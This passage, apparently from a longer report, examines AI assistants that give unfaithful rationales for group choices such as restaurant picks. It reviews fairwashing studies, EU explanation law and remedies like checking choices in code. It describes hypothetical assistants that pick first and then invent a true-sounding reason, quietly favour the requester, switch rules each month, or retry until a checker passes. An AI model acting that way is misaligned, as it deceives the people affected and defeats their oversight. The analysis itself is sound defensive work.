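Contesting a choice means challenging it on stated grounds, with some chance of changing it. A group member might argue that the assistant misread a rating, misapplied its rule, used the wrong rule or let something improper influence the choice. Each argument needs different information. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. She writes that people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, while people with a right against discrimination need to see which factors went into the decision.

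### What each objection needs

The next table repeats the ratings that three members gave four options, with the rules under which each option wins.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Wins under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 0 | APP with a threshold of 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | LMS |
| C | 10 | 2 | 1 | MPL |
| D | 9 | 6 | 3 | ADD and head-to-head votes |

Suppose the assistant picks D and says that D has the highest total. Member 3 would rather have B.

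Member 3 might discover that the assistant recorded their rating of B as a 4 when they had written a 9. The correction raises B's total from 14 to 19, above D's 18, so an assistant that adds up the ratings should now pick B. An assistant that compares options head-to-head should still pick D, because member 3 already preferred B to D and the other two members still don't. Without knowing which rule the assistant used, member 3 can't tell whether the misreading mattered. If the assistant used totals but claimed to have used head-to-head votes, member 3 might drop an objection that should have succeeded.

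Member 3 adds up the ratings to check whether the assistant misapplied its rule, and finds that D does have the highest total. This check is conclusive only if the assistant chose by total. The assistant may instead have been looking for the option with the highest minimum rating, missed that B's lowest rating is 4 and D's is 3, and then written a reason that fitted D. In that case, member 3 lost their favourite, B, because of a mistake that adding up the ratings can't reveal.

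A false rationale interferes less with an objection to the rule itself. Member 3 can argue that the group should protect its least satisfied member. If the others agree, they can tell the assistant to use LMS, which current models apply correctly to tables this small. The harm here falls mostly on people who never object. Giving member 1's ratings double weight also makes D the winner. If the assistant did that but said it used totals, someone who thinks totals are fair will accept D, even though they would have called the double weight unfair.

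Improper influence is the hardest problem to challenge without a faithful rationale. The person who typed the request may have praised D, or the assistant's developer may earn a commission on it, and a table of ratings won't show either. If the remark or the commission changed the choice, a faithful rationale would have to mention it. A false rationale looks complete without it, so nobody has a reason to look further.

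### A defence for every option

Each of the four options wins under some reasonable rule, so an assistant that chose before looking for reasons could defend any of them using only true statements. A is the only option that two members rated 7 or higher. Nobody rated B below 4. C got the only 10, and D has the highest total.

Refuting a false rationale may not change the decision. Suppose the assistant picks C because it is member 1's favourite, but says that C has the highest total. Member 3 adds up the ratings and points out that C's total, 13, is the lowest of the four. The assistant can apologise, keep C and cite member 1's rating of 10 instead. If the total had decided the choice, the correction would have led to D. The assistant might also switch to B, since a user's opinion can sway a model's answer, but then member 3 would have changed the decision by complaining rather than by being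 right.

Four rules are enough to defend four options, and a slightly more flexible rule can defend many more. Suppose each member i has a personal minimum tᵢ, and the group chooses the option x with the highest value of

minᵢ ( r(i, x) − tᵢ )

The rule chooses the option that comes closest to meeting everyone's minimum, or clears the minimums by the most. An assistant that has already chosen A can make this reasonable-sounding rule select A by setting the minimums at A's own ratings, 8, 7 and 0. A then scores 0, while D scores −1, B −3 and C −5. The same method works for any option unless some other option is at least as good for every member.

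Some options can't be defended this way. If everyone prefers D to E, no sensible rule picks E. But few options are that bad when tastes differ. With four members, ten options and independent random ratings, an average of about seven options have no alternative that everyone prefers. Real friends' tastes are more alike than random ratings, so the number would usually be lower for them.

The justifier has even more freedom to choose a rationale when there is a series of decisions. In the next table, the assistant chooses between two restaurants each month and always picks the one member 1 prefers. Each cell gives the ratings of members 1, 2 and 3 in order.

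| Month | Chosen | Rejected | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 3 | Highest single rating |
| 2 | 8, 7, 3 | 4, 9, 4 | Highest total |
| 3 | 8, 4, 4 | 3, 9, 8 | Highest minimum |
| 4 | 8, 7, 0 | 6, 6, 10 | Most ratings of 7 or more |

All four reasons are arithmetically correct, but if the assistant had used ADD, LMS or MPL every month, member 1 would have got their preferred restaurant only once, and under APP only twice. Someone reading the rationales would see an assistant adapting its method to the occasion. They could see the tilt toward member 1 only in the record of who got their preferred restaurant. Four months are too few to be sure of the tilt, because member 1 would have had a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four even if the assistant had tossed a coin each time.

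### Fairwashing

A company can deliberately look for convenient reasons. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false belief that a model respects ethical values, and they built a program to show how easy this is. They trained one model to predict from US census records who earned more than $50,000, and another to predict from Florida criminal records who would reoffend within two years. They measured each model's unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women, or of white and black people, who received a positive prediction.

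Their program then searched for a short list of if–then rules to present as the explanation of the model. It looked for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

Here error is the share of the model's decisions that the list fails to reproduce, K is the number of rules in the list, and λ penalises long lists. The weight β sets how much the explanation's apparent fairness counts.

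On the census data, the model's unfairness was 0.13. The program found a list that matched 90.8% of the model's decisions with an unfairness of 0.058. On the criminal records, it cut the apparent unfairness from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list matched only 74.8% of decisions. An auditing tool that ranks attributes by influence put gender second for the census model but last for its explanation.

The program did even better against people who complained alone. An explanation for one person only has to match the decision about that person. The researchers looked for such an explanation for each of 2,634 women and 285 black people with unfavourable predictions. At the highest setting of β, they found one for every person, and the explanations for the women had no measurable unfairness.

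Complaining together therefore helps. An explanation that had to cover everyone was wrong about one in eleven census decisions and one in four criminal-records decisions. A group of complainants could have pointed to those mismatches, but someone complaining alone had none to show. An outvoted friend with only one dinner to argue about is in much the same position.

Aïvodji and colleagues had hoped that complaints from people outside the original group might expose a false explanation, because their rule lists fitted those people slightly less well. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such explanations could also justify a model's later unfair decisions and carried over to other models. They expect detecting them to be difficult in practice.

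These experiments concern bias between demographic groups, so they apply to aggregation rules only by analogy. They also involve a deliberate search by someone with something to hide, whereas a language model that has already written its choice can generate an argument for it without such a search or motive.

Even a true explanation can do damage. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that lends mainly to one demographic group for no good reason. It points out that the bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income. That may well be true, but it encourages the applicant to try to earn more even though they have grounds to complain.

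### When interests differ

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where everyone wants the same thing from an explanation, such as when engineers debug a model, from settings where interests conflict, such as when a bank explains a decision to an applicant it has rejected. The applicant wants grounds for a challenge, while the bank is better off with an explanation that nobody can challenge. An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true, and in this setting the explainer has little incentive to make it true.

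The bank would also have many possible explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model. One gave a lot of weight to the first of twelve attributes, while another ranked the ninth attribute highest. A provider can choose the method, adjust its settings, and sometimes choose the data it uses for comparison, all without lying outright.

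They go further and argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. This seems too pessimistic for a model that always picks the ADD winner, since we can fairly say that it adds up the ratings. But they may be right about a model that switches between ADD and LMS on the same prompt, and any rationale that names one fixed rule will overstate how consistent that model's process was.

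Friends choosing a restaurant fall between the engineers and the bank, because they like each other and will eat together whatever happens, but tonight they want different things. Member 1 got the restaurant they wanted, so they have no particular reason to question the explanation. The company behind the assistant may care which restaurant gets the booking. Monthly dinners ought to help, because an explainer has more reason to be truthful if it expects to deal with the same people again. According to Bordt and colleagues, though, that works only if people can test the explanations.

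### The legal right to an explanation

European judges have considered a case in which a credit agency apparently didn't follow the procedure it described. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had rated her a bad risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and showed her a score indicating very good credit. A Viennese court saw clear signs that this information was wrong, and asked the EU's highest court what she had a right to know.

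In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman assessed by an agency could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and exists mainly to let people contest automated decisions. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described, the agency must explain how it reached the real one.

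That comes close to a legal duty to give a faithful rationale, but enforcing it is harder. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that CK would need the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers to verify what the agency told her. The Court of Justice did not guarantee her all of this. A company that says the information includes trade secrets or other people's data must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. A group would face the same difficulty, because explaining to member 3 why D beat B means disclosing how members 1 and 2 rated the two options.

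In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation. The 2025 ruling recognises a right to an explanation, but only for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. It gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the text as amended in July 2026. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

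Article 86 does not contain the words "actually applied". BEUC argues that the Court's interpretation should also apply to it, since both laws call for "meaningful" information so that people can use their other rights. This reading is sensible, but the Court ruled only on the GDPR.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements have separate dates. For Annex III systems, the requirements begin on 2 December 2027, after a 16-month delay, according to *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. So Article 86 formally applies already, but will probably have little practical effect until then.

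Neither law is much use to four friends choosing a restaurant, because a recommendation has no legal or similarly significant effect and they can ignore it. The duty in Article 86 also falls on a "deployer", and the Act's definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Group choices at work are more likely to be covered. An employer that used a model to decide which team member to promote might owe the others an explanation.

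### People rationalise too

People also give false reasons for their choices, often without knowing it. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. If Anna picked the restaurant every month, her reasons might be no more faithful than the assistant's.

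This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the friends would get the real reason from Anna, but it doesn't make the assistant's reason any more useful to Leo when he wants to object. The friends also know Anna, and after a while they will notice that she keeps choosing Thai food. Her habits affect one group, whereas a model that leans towards whoever types the request does so in every group that uses it. But the assistant is much easier to test. Leo can paste the same ratings into a new conversation with the names swapped, which wouldn't work with Anna because she would remember the first time.

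### Reasons that bind

A stated reason can be valuable even if it doesn't describe anyone's psychology. Nobody can be certain what moved a judge, but, as *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* explains, later courts use the reasons in the written opinion to decide which new cases are similar. A published reason therefore constrains future decisions whether or not it caused the first one. On this view, it hardly matters how an assistant arrived at D, as long as it follows "highest total" next time.

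A group's reason for a decision can also differ from its members' own reasons. Kornhauser and Sager, in *The Many as One*, describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro for its food, and Lisa wants the rib restaurant for its food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. So two of the three care most about food, and two think the rib restaurant has the better food, yet two want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should obviously go to the bistro. If Lisa objects, the others have to defend only majority rule, not Jane's laziness. Majority rule treats the friends equally and roughly maximises their welfare.

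The example also shows how easily a plausible rationale could be wrong. "Two of you preferred the bistro" is faithful. "Most of you wanted good food, and the bistro has the best" sounds more thoughtful, but most of the group doesn't think the bistro has the best food.

When a group makes a judgement instead of pooling preferences, its reasons can conflict with the result. In Kornhauser and Sager's contract case, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it.

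| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's two findings together imply that the defendant is liable, but most of the judges conclude that the defendant is not. All three judges are honest and consistent, and the result depends on whether the court votes on the issues or on the outcome. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that when the US Supreme Court faces this kind of conflict, the outcome that most of the judges favour stands and the winner is clear. However, legal scholars find that such decisions make confusing precedents.

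An ordinary assistant's rationale doesn't bind its later choices as a precedent would. The next conversation may not even contain the rationale, and nobody is responsible for comparing the new choice with the old reason. Models also don't reliably keep to one rule, or to values they have stated, even when reminded of them. In court, the losing side can also challenge the published reasons on appeal, and a successful challenge may overturn the judgment, whereas C remained the choice even after member 3 showed that it did not have the highest total. The comparison with courts is a good argument for holding assistants to the rules they state, but it doesn't excuse a false rationale from an assistant that nobody holds to those rules.

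### Attacking the outcome instead

A member can also ignore the rationale and object to the result. If the assistant picks A, member 3 can say "I gave that a zero" without knowing how the assistant chose it. Similarly, Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner conducting an audit can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that it is usually better to test the decisions directly.

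This objection is serious because it identifies a limit on the harm a false rationale can do. When everyone can see the ratings, they can spot a misread number, or a chosen option that everybody likes less than another, whatever the assistant wrote. But to object to an outcome, people need a standard for judging it. Member 3's zero rules out A only if the friends agree that nobody should have to put up with a zero, and on the A–D ratings every option can be defended by some standard. Testing the assistant's decisions directly also requires many of them, and member 3 has only tonight's, not the thousands an auditor can run.

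### Vague reasons and false ones

A false reason that people can check may be better than a vague one. If the assistant says it picked C because "it suits the group best", member 3 has nothing specific to refute. But if it says C has the highest total, the friends can do the arithmetic in a minute and see that the claim is wrong. They then learn to distrust the assistant's explanations, which is useful even if they still end up at C.

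The advantage depends on members being able to see the ratings and bothering to check them. If they have no ratings to check, a specific false rationale is worse than a vague one, because it seems to have already answered the question "best in what way?", which a vague rationale would prompt members to ask.

A rationale is even worse when its numbers are right but the cause it gives is wrong, as when the assistant says "C got the highest single rating" but really chose C to please member 1. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between kinds of unfaithful reasoning. They class reasoning that describes a process the model didn't use as actively misleading, but say reasoning that leaves out a shortcut can still be useful if somebody validates it, because it is "lossy, not false". By that standard, "C got the highest rating, and I also gave extra weight to the person who asked" would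 be a far better rationale than the accurate first half alone, even without the amount of extra weight.

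## Ways to make the stated rule the one that decides

Member 3 could contest a choice much more easily if it had to follow from the assistant's stated rule. Developers can achieve this partly by asking the model for its criterion, or fully by no longer letting the model choose. The table lists five remedies, from weakest to strongest, and what each does about the four kinds of mismatch.

| Remedy | Misapplied rule | Different rule from the one stated | Reason too vague to test | Match by coincidence |
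|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the criterion | remains | remains | mostly removed | remains |
| Name the rule before seeing the ratings | remains | less likely | mostly removed | less likely |
| Recompute and flag | detected | detected if the winners differ | flagged as untestable | remains |
| Compute the choice in code | removed | removed | depends on the wording | removed |
| Group picks the rule, code applies it | removed | removed | removed | removed |

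### Asking for the criterion

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to pick its rule from a list and give any threshold it used. The model then has to name a rule, such as ADD or LMS, instead of giving a vague reason like "suits everyone best". It can still add the ratings incorrectly or name a rule it didn't use.

A precise answer can be less accurate than a vague one. If a model favours the option with the highest product of ratings but the list of rules offers only ADD and LMS, naming either would be wrong, so the list should include "none of these". The prompt should also define each rule, because Hosseini and Khanna found that models often misused the definitions of fairness criteria.

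### Naming the rule first

People also adjust their criteria to suit a choice, and committing to criteria in advance can prevent this. In *Constructed Criteria*, a 2005 article on job discrimination, participants assigned male and female applicants to gender-stereotypical jobs. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured gender had, but didn't see the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

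A developer can get a similar commitment from an assistant by describing the occasion and asking for a rule, then adding the ratings in a later request. This would have made it harder for the assistant to favour member 1 at all four of the monthly dinners described earlier, because it did so by changing its rule each time.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how strict such a commitment has to be. Five small open models judged which of two summaries was better. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others were told to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. Under the strictest procedure, judges wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, could not edit the notes afterwards,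 and had to score the summaries from the notes alone.

The judges saw false labels first and the true ones later. Judges who had given immediate verdicts changed them in 76% to 85% of cases. Considering the criteria first barely helped (76% to 82%), but locking the notes reduced the rate to between 5% and 22%.

When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges that considered the criteria first were more susceptible to the padding. Between 90% and 97% of the resulting movement in their verdicts was towards the padded summary, compared with 35% to 70% for immediate verdicts and at most 18% with locked notes. The shifts were modest, at no more than 14 percentage points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

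These results are about judging summaries rather than choosing a restaurant, but they suggest that naming a broad criterion in advance does little to constrain a model's choice. An assistant that announces "fairness" before it sees the A–D ratings can still defend any of the four options, while one that announces "least misery, with ties going to the higher total" can defend only B.

Even after committing to an exact rule, the model can make a mistake or override the rule, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did at poker. The person typing can also repeat the first request until the model names a rule they like.

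### Recomputing the named rule

Once the model has named an exact rule, ordinary code can check the choice:

```
check(ratings, choice, rule):
    if rule is not ADD, LMS, MPL or APP with a threshold t:
        return "cannot check: no exact rule"
    if any rating is missing:
        return "cannot check: ratings incomplete"
    for each option x:
        ADD: score[x] = sum of x's ratings
        LMS: score[x] = lowest of x's ratings
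        MPL: score[x] = highest of x's ratings
        APP: score[x] = number of x's ratings that are t or more
    winners = all options with the highest score
    if choice is in winners:
        return "consistent"
    return "mismatch: the rule picks", winners
```

The next table shows the results for five possible replies about the A–D ratings.

| Choice | Stated reason | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
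| D | Highest total | ADD | consistent |
| C | Highest total | ADD | mismatch: the rule picks D |
| D | Highest minimum | LMS | mismatch: the rule picks B |
| A | Most ratings of 7 or more | APP, t = 7 | consistent |
| D | Suits everyone best | none | cannot check: no exact rule |

When the checker finds a mismatch, the program should keep the stated rule and replace the choice. If the developer instead sends the second reply back to the model and asks it to try again, the model could keep C and cite the highest single rating, which would pass. Repeated retries would let the model find a passable reason for whatever it had already chosen.

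A checker that only flags mismatches also can't detect when the model reaches the right choice by a different rule. D passes as the ADD winner whether the model added up the ratings or picked D because it is every member's second choice. This matters much less if the program always replaces a wrong choice, because the group then gets the option with the highest total however the model chose, and "D has the highest total" is a faithful account of the whole system. But the model's suggestion then makes no difference except in a tie, so the developer might as well leave it out.

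### Computing the choice in code

Code can apply the rule, leaving the language model only to describe the result. PolyLens and other early group recommenders also made the choice in code. This design rules out arithmetic slips, hidden rules and coincidental matches, but the description can still be wrong. A model that receives the result "D, ADD, 18" might write that D "has something for everyone". A fixed template would avoid this.

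The code must also implement the right rule, which is less certain if a model writes the code. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on matching problems, such as pairing two sets of people according to their rankings of each other. For one type of matching, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that used only one side's rankings, although the definition required both. For larger problems of another type, Claude Sonnet 4.5's code searched only a random sample of the possible allocations.

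The rules for choosing a restaurant are simpler, but a small misreading can change the result there too. A wins under APP with a threshold of 7, but A, C and D tie if the code counts only ratings above 7. It is safer for a programmer to write each rule once and let the model select one by name.

Code can apply a rule even when the group has no list of options, such as when it wants to write a joint statement. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that asking a model for a fair statement hides the model's trade-offs and gives the model control over the agenda. They instead represent each person with a language model, for example one prompted with that person's opinion. Multiplying the probabilities that this model assigns to each successive token in a statement gives that person's score for the statement. A search program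 then looks for the statement with the highest minimum score across people, which is LMS applied to text.

In one example, one person wants solar energy and the other wants nuclear. A statement favouring a diverse portfolio scores 0.56 for the first person and 0.63 for the second, while one prioritising solar scores 0.49 and 0.14. LMS picks the diverse portfolio. The rule is explicit, though the scores still depend on how a language model interprets each person's opinion.

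### When a model picks the rule

In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot and colleagues tried to combine exact rules with some flexibility. Code applies six rules, and a small language model trained on survey answers scores each resulting candidate five times. The group gets the candidate with the highest average score.

To test the system, the researchers asked 284 people to rate recommendations for fictional groups from −3 to 3. Each participant saw recommendations from only one of the seven methods. The table shows the average ratings.

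| | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ADD | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| LMS | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| APP | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| "Majority" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| MPL | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's selections scored highest on fairness and consensus, but not by much. They beat turn-taking on fairness by 0.21 points. With about 160 ratings per method, the standard error of that difference is at least 0.19, so the lead could easily be chance. Overall, the methods differed significantly only on consensus. The benefit was clearest in groups split into two camps, where people found the model's selections significantly fairer than those of ADD or APP.

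A system like this could truthfully explain both the choice and the rule. If it picked B from the A–D ratings, it could report that B has the highest minimum rating, 4, and that it used LMS because the model predicted better ratings for B than for the other candidates. Anyone with the ratings and the predicted scores could check both statements.

No step in the procedure selects a rule by how much tastes differ, so it might be false to add that LMS suits a group with such different tastes. The model only predicts scores, and nobody knows exactly what it bases them on.

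The model writes a short justification with its scores, but these justifications may not be the real reasons for them. The original survey recorded people's scores without their reasons, so Waterschoot and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write justifications to fit the existing scores, then trained the small model on them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote several justifications for the same score, which expanded the training set from 890 examples to 5,318. The researchers say people's own reasons would be better and plan to collect them.

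Picking the rule after seeing the ratings also brings back the problem from the four monthly dinners. The code could apply each month's rule correctly while the model kept picking rules that favoured member 1. Nothing suggests this system does that, but checking each choice against its rule would not reveal such a bias.

### Letting the group pick the rule

If the group picks the rule, the reason for using it is that the group picked it. When told not to decide for themselves, the models in Du's study usually asked which approach to use, but they asked the person typing, who was one of the two people affected.

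In Du's example with options C and D, asking the user to choose between the highest total and the highest minimum amounts to asking whether they prefer an option they rated 1 or one they rated 4.

Asking everyone which rule to use doesn't resolve their disagreement if they already know which restaurant each rule would pick, because each member would vote for the rule that picks their favourite. On the A–D ratings, member 1 would vote for MPL, member 2 for APP with a threshold of 7, and member 3 for LMS. Nobody would vote for ADD, which picks everyone's second choice.

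It is better for the group to agree on a rule before anyone rates the options, perhaps after seeing what each rule would have picked for past dinners. If code then applies the rule, the group knows how the choice was made and who chose the rule. Members may still regret the rule, but they can change it for next time.

### Proofs that members can check

A record of the calculation can show that the program applied its rule correctly, but not that the rule led to a good decision. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and proposes explaining results with short proofs based on principles that most people would accept.

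For example, suppose that members 1 and 2 rank three restaurants in the order P, Q, R, and member 3 ranks them R, Q, P. The proof that P should win has three steps:

1. If only member 1 voted, P should win, because it is member 1's favourite.
2. If only members 2 and 3 voted, all three restaurants should tie, because the two rankings are exact opposites.
3. If two sets of voters are combined, any options that win in both should be the winners overall. Only P wins in both, so P should win.

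P also wins under the Borda rule, which gives an option one point each time a member ranks it above another option. Member 3 might object that Q is a better compromise because nobody ranks it last. But member 3 can reject the proof only by rejecting one of its principles, which gives the group something specific to discuss.

Peters and colleagues proved that every Borda result has a proof of this kind, whose length grows at most with the square of the number of options. The number of voters affects the length much less. Their proof for a mayoral election with more than 3,000 voters is barely longer than their proof for an example with eight. Such proofs work well for choosing among a handful of restaurants, but they consider them impractical for hundreds of charities.

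Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, built a program that searches for such proofs. It takes a set of rankings, a proposed result and a list of principles, and looks for applications of the principles that together rule out every other result, all of which are needed to do so. The justification can be post hoc, since any method may have produced the proposed result.

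Having a program look for a proof is still much safer than letting a model write its own justification, because Boixel and Endriss proved that the same set of principles can't justify two different results for the same rankings. They require at least one voting rule to satisfy all the principles in the set. If the principles justified two results, that rule would have to produce both at once, which is impossible. But different sets of principles can justify different results, so the group needs to agree on its principles before the program looks for a proof.

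In the A–D ratings, D beats each of the other three options head-to-head. If the group accepts the single principle that such an option should win, those three results prove that D should be chosen. Members can ignore the other comparisons, which form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) gives efficient methods for finding the smallest set of head-to-head results that guarantees a winner under each of five voting rules.

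Member 3 can still reject the head-to-head principle because it ignores how much each person likes an option. Someone also has to choose which proof to show when several are possible. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) notes that a committee election's outcome usually has many valid explanations, which emphasise different aspects of the votes.

Boixel and Endriss's program was also slow, taking 5 to 30 minutes to find all the minimal proofs for a result with three voters and three options. In *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (2022), Nardi, Boixel and Endriss developed a faster method that they consider efficient enough for practical use.

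### Turning words into ratings

All of these checks need ratings or rankings, but people usually say what they want in words. Han and colleagues point out that standard fair division methods can't use such preferences directly. A language model can convert them into numbers, but the conversion may then determine the result.

Suppose member 3 writes that B is "okay" and D is "okay, I suppose". One model might convert this to a 4 for B and a 3 for D, as in the A–D ratings, and LMS would pick B. Another might convert the same words to a 7 and a 6. B's lowest rating would be 5, from members 1 and 2, and D's would be 6, so LMS would pick D. Both conversions preserve member 3's order of preference, and the checker would pass either result.

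Models may not make these conversions reliably. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports that a model can be less accurate when a comparison depends on numerical trade-offs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single set of money values could account for all of a model's numerical answers about preferences. As the title indicates, the answers were inconsistent.

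Turning preferences into numbers may also lose some of what people meant. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), models decided which projects to fund from a shared budget. Their decisions had an average normalised utility of 0.695 when the models read people's preferences in words and 0.673 when they read them as tables of numbers. The difference is small, but it suggests that putting everything into a table makes the decisions worse.

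The assistant can reduce these problems by showing members the ratings it inferred and letting them correct any errors before the code runs. The group can also use a rule that depends only on how each member ranks the options. D wins every head-to-head comparison under both readings of member 3's message.

A fixed rule also ignores anything the ratings leave out. If the group uses ADD and member 3 has a nut allergy that makes D unsafe, ADD still picks D. The group could agree in advance to exclude any restaurant where someone can't eat safely, much as MusicFX excluded stations that anyone strongly disliked. If the model can make its own exceptions, it can again adjust the procedure somewhat to fit a choice, so it should report each exception along with the rule.

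Here, the assistant would report that D had the highest total, 18, but was unsafe for member 3, so A won with 15. With this exception, member 3 avoids the nuts but ends up at A, the restaurant they rated 0. Because the assistant has stated both the rule and the exception, member 3 can see why A won and ask the group to use LMS instead, which would pick B.
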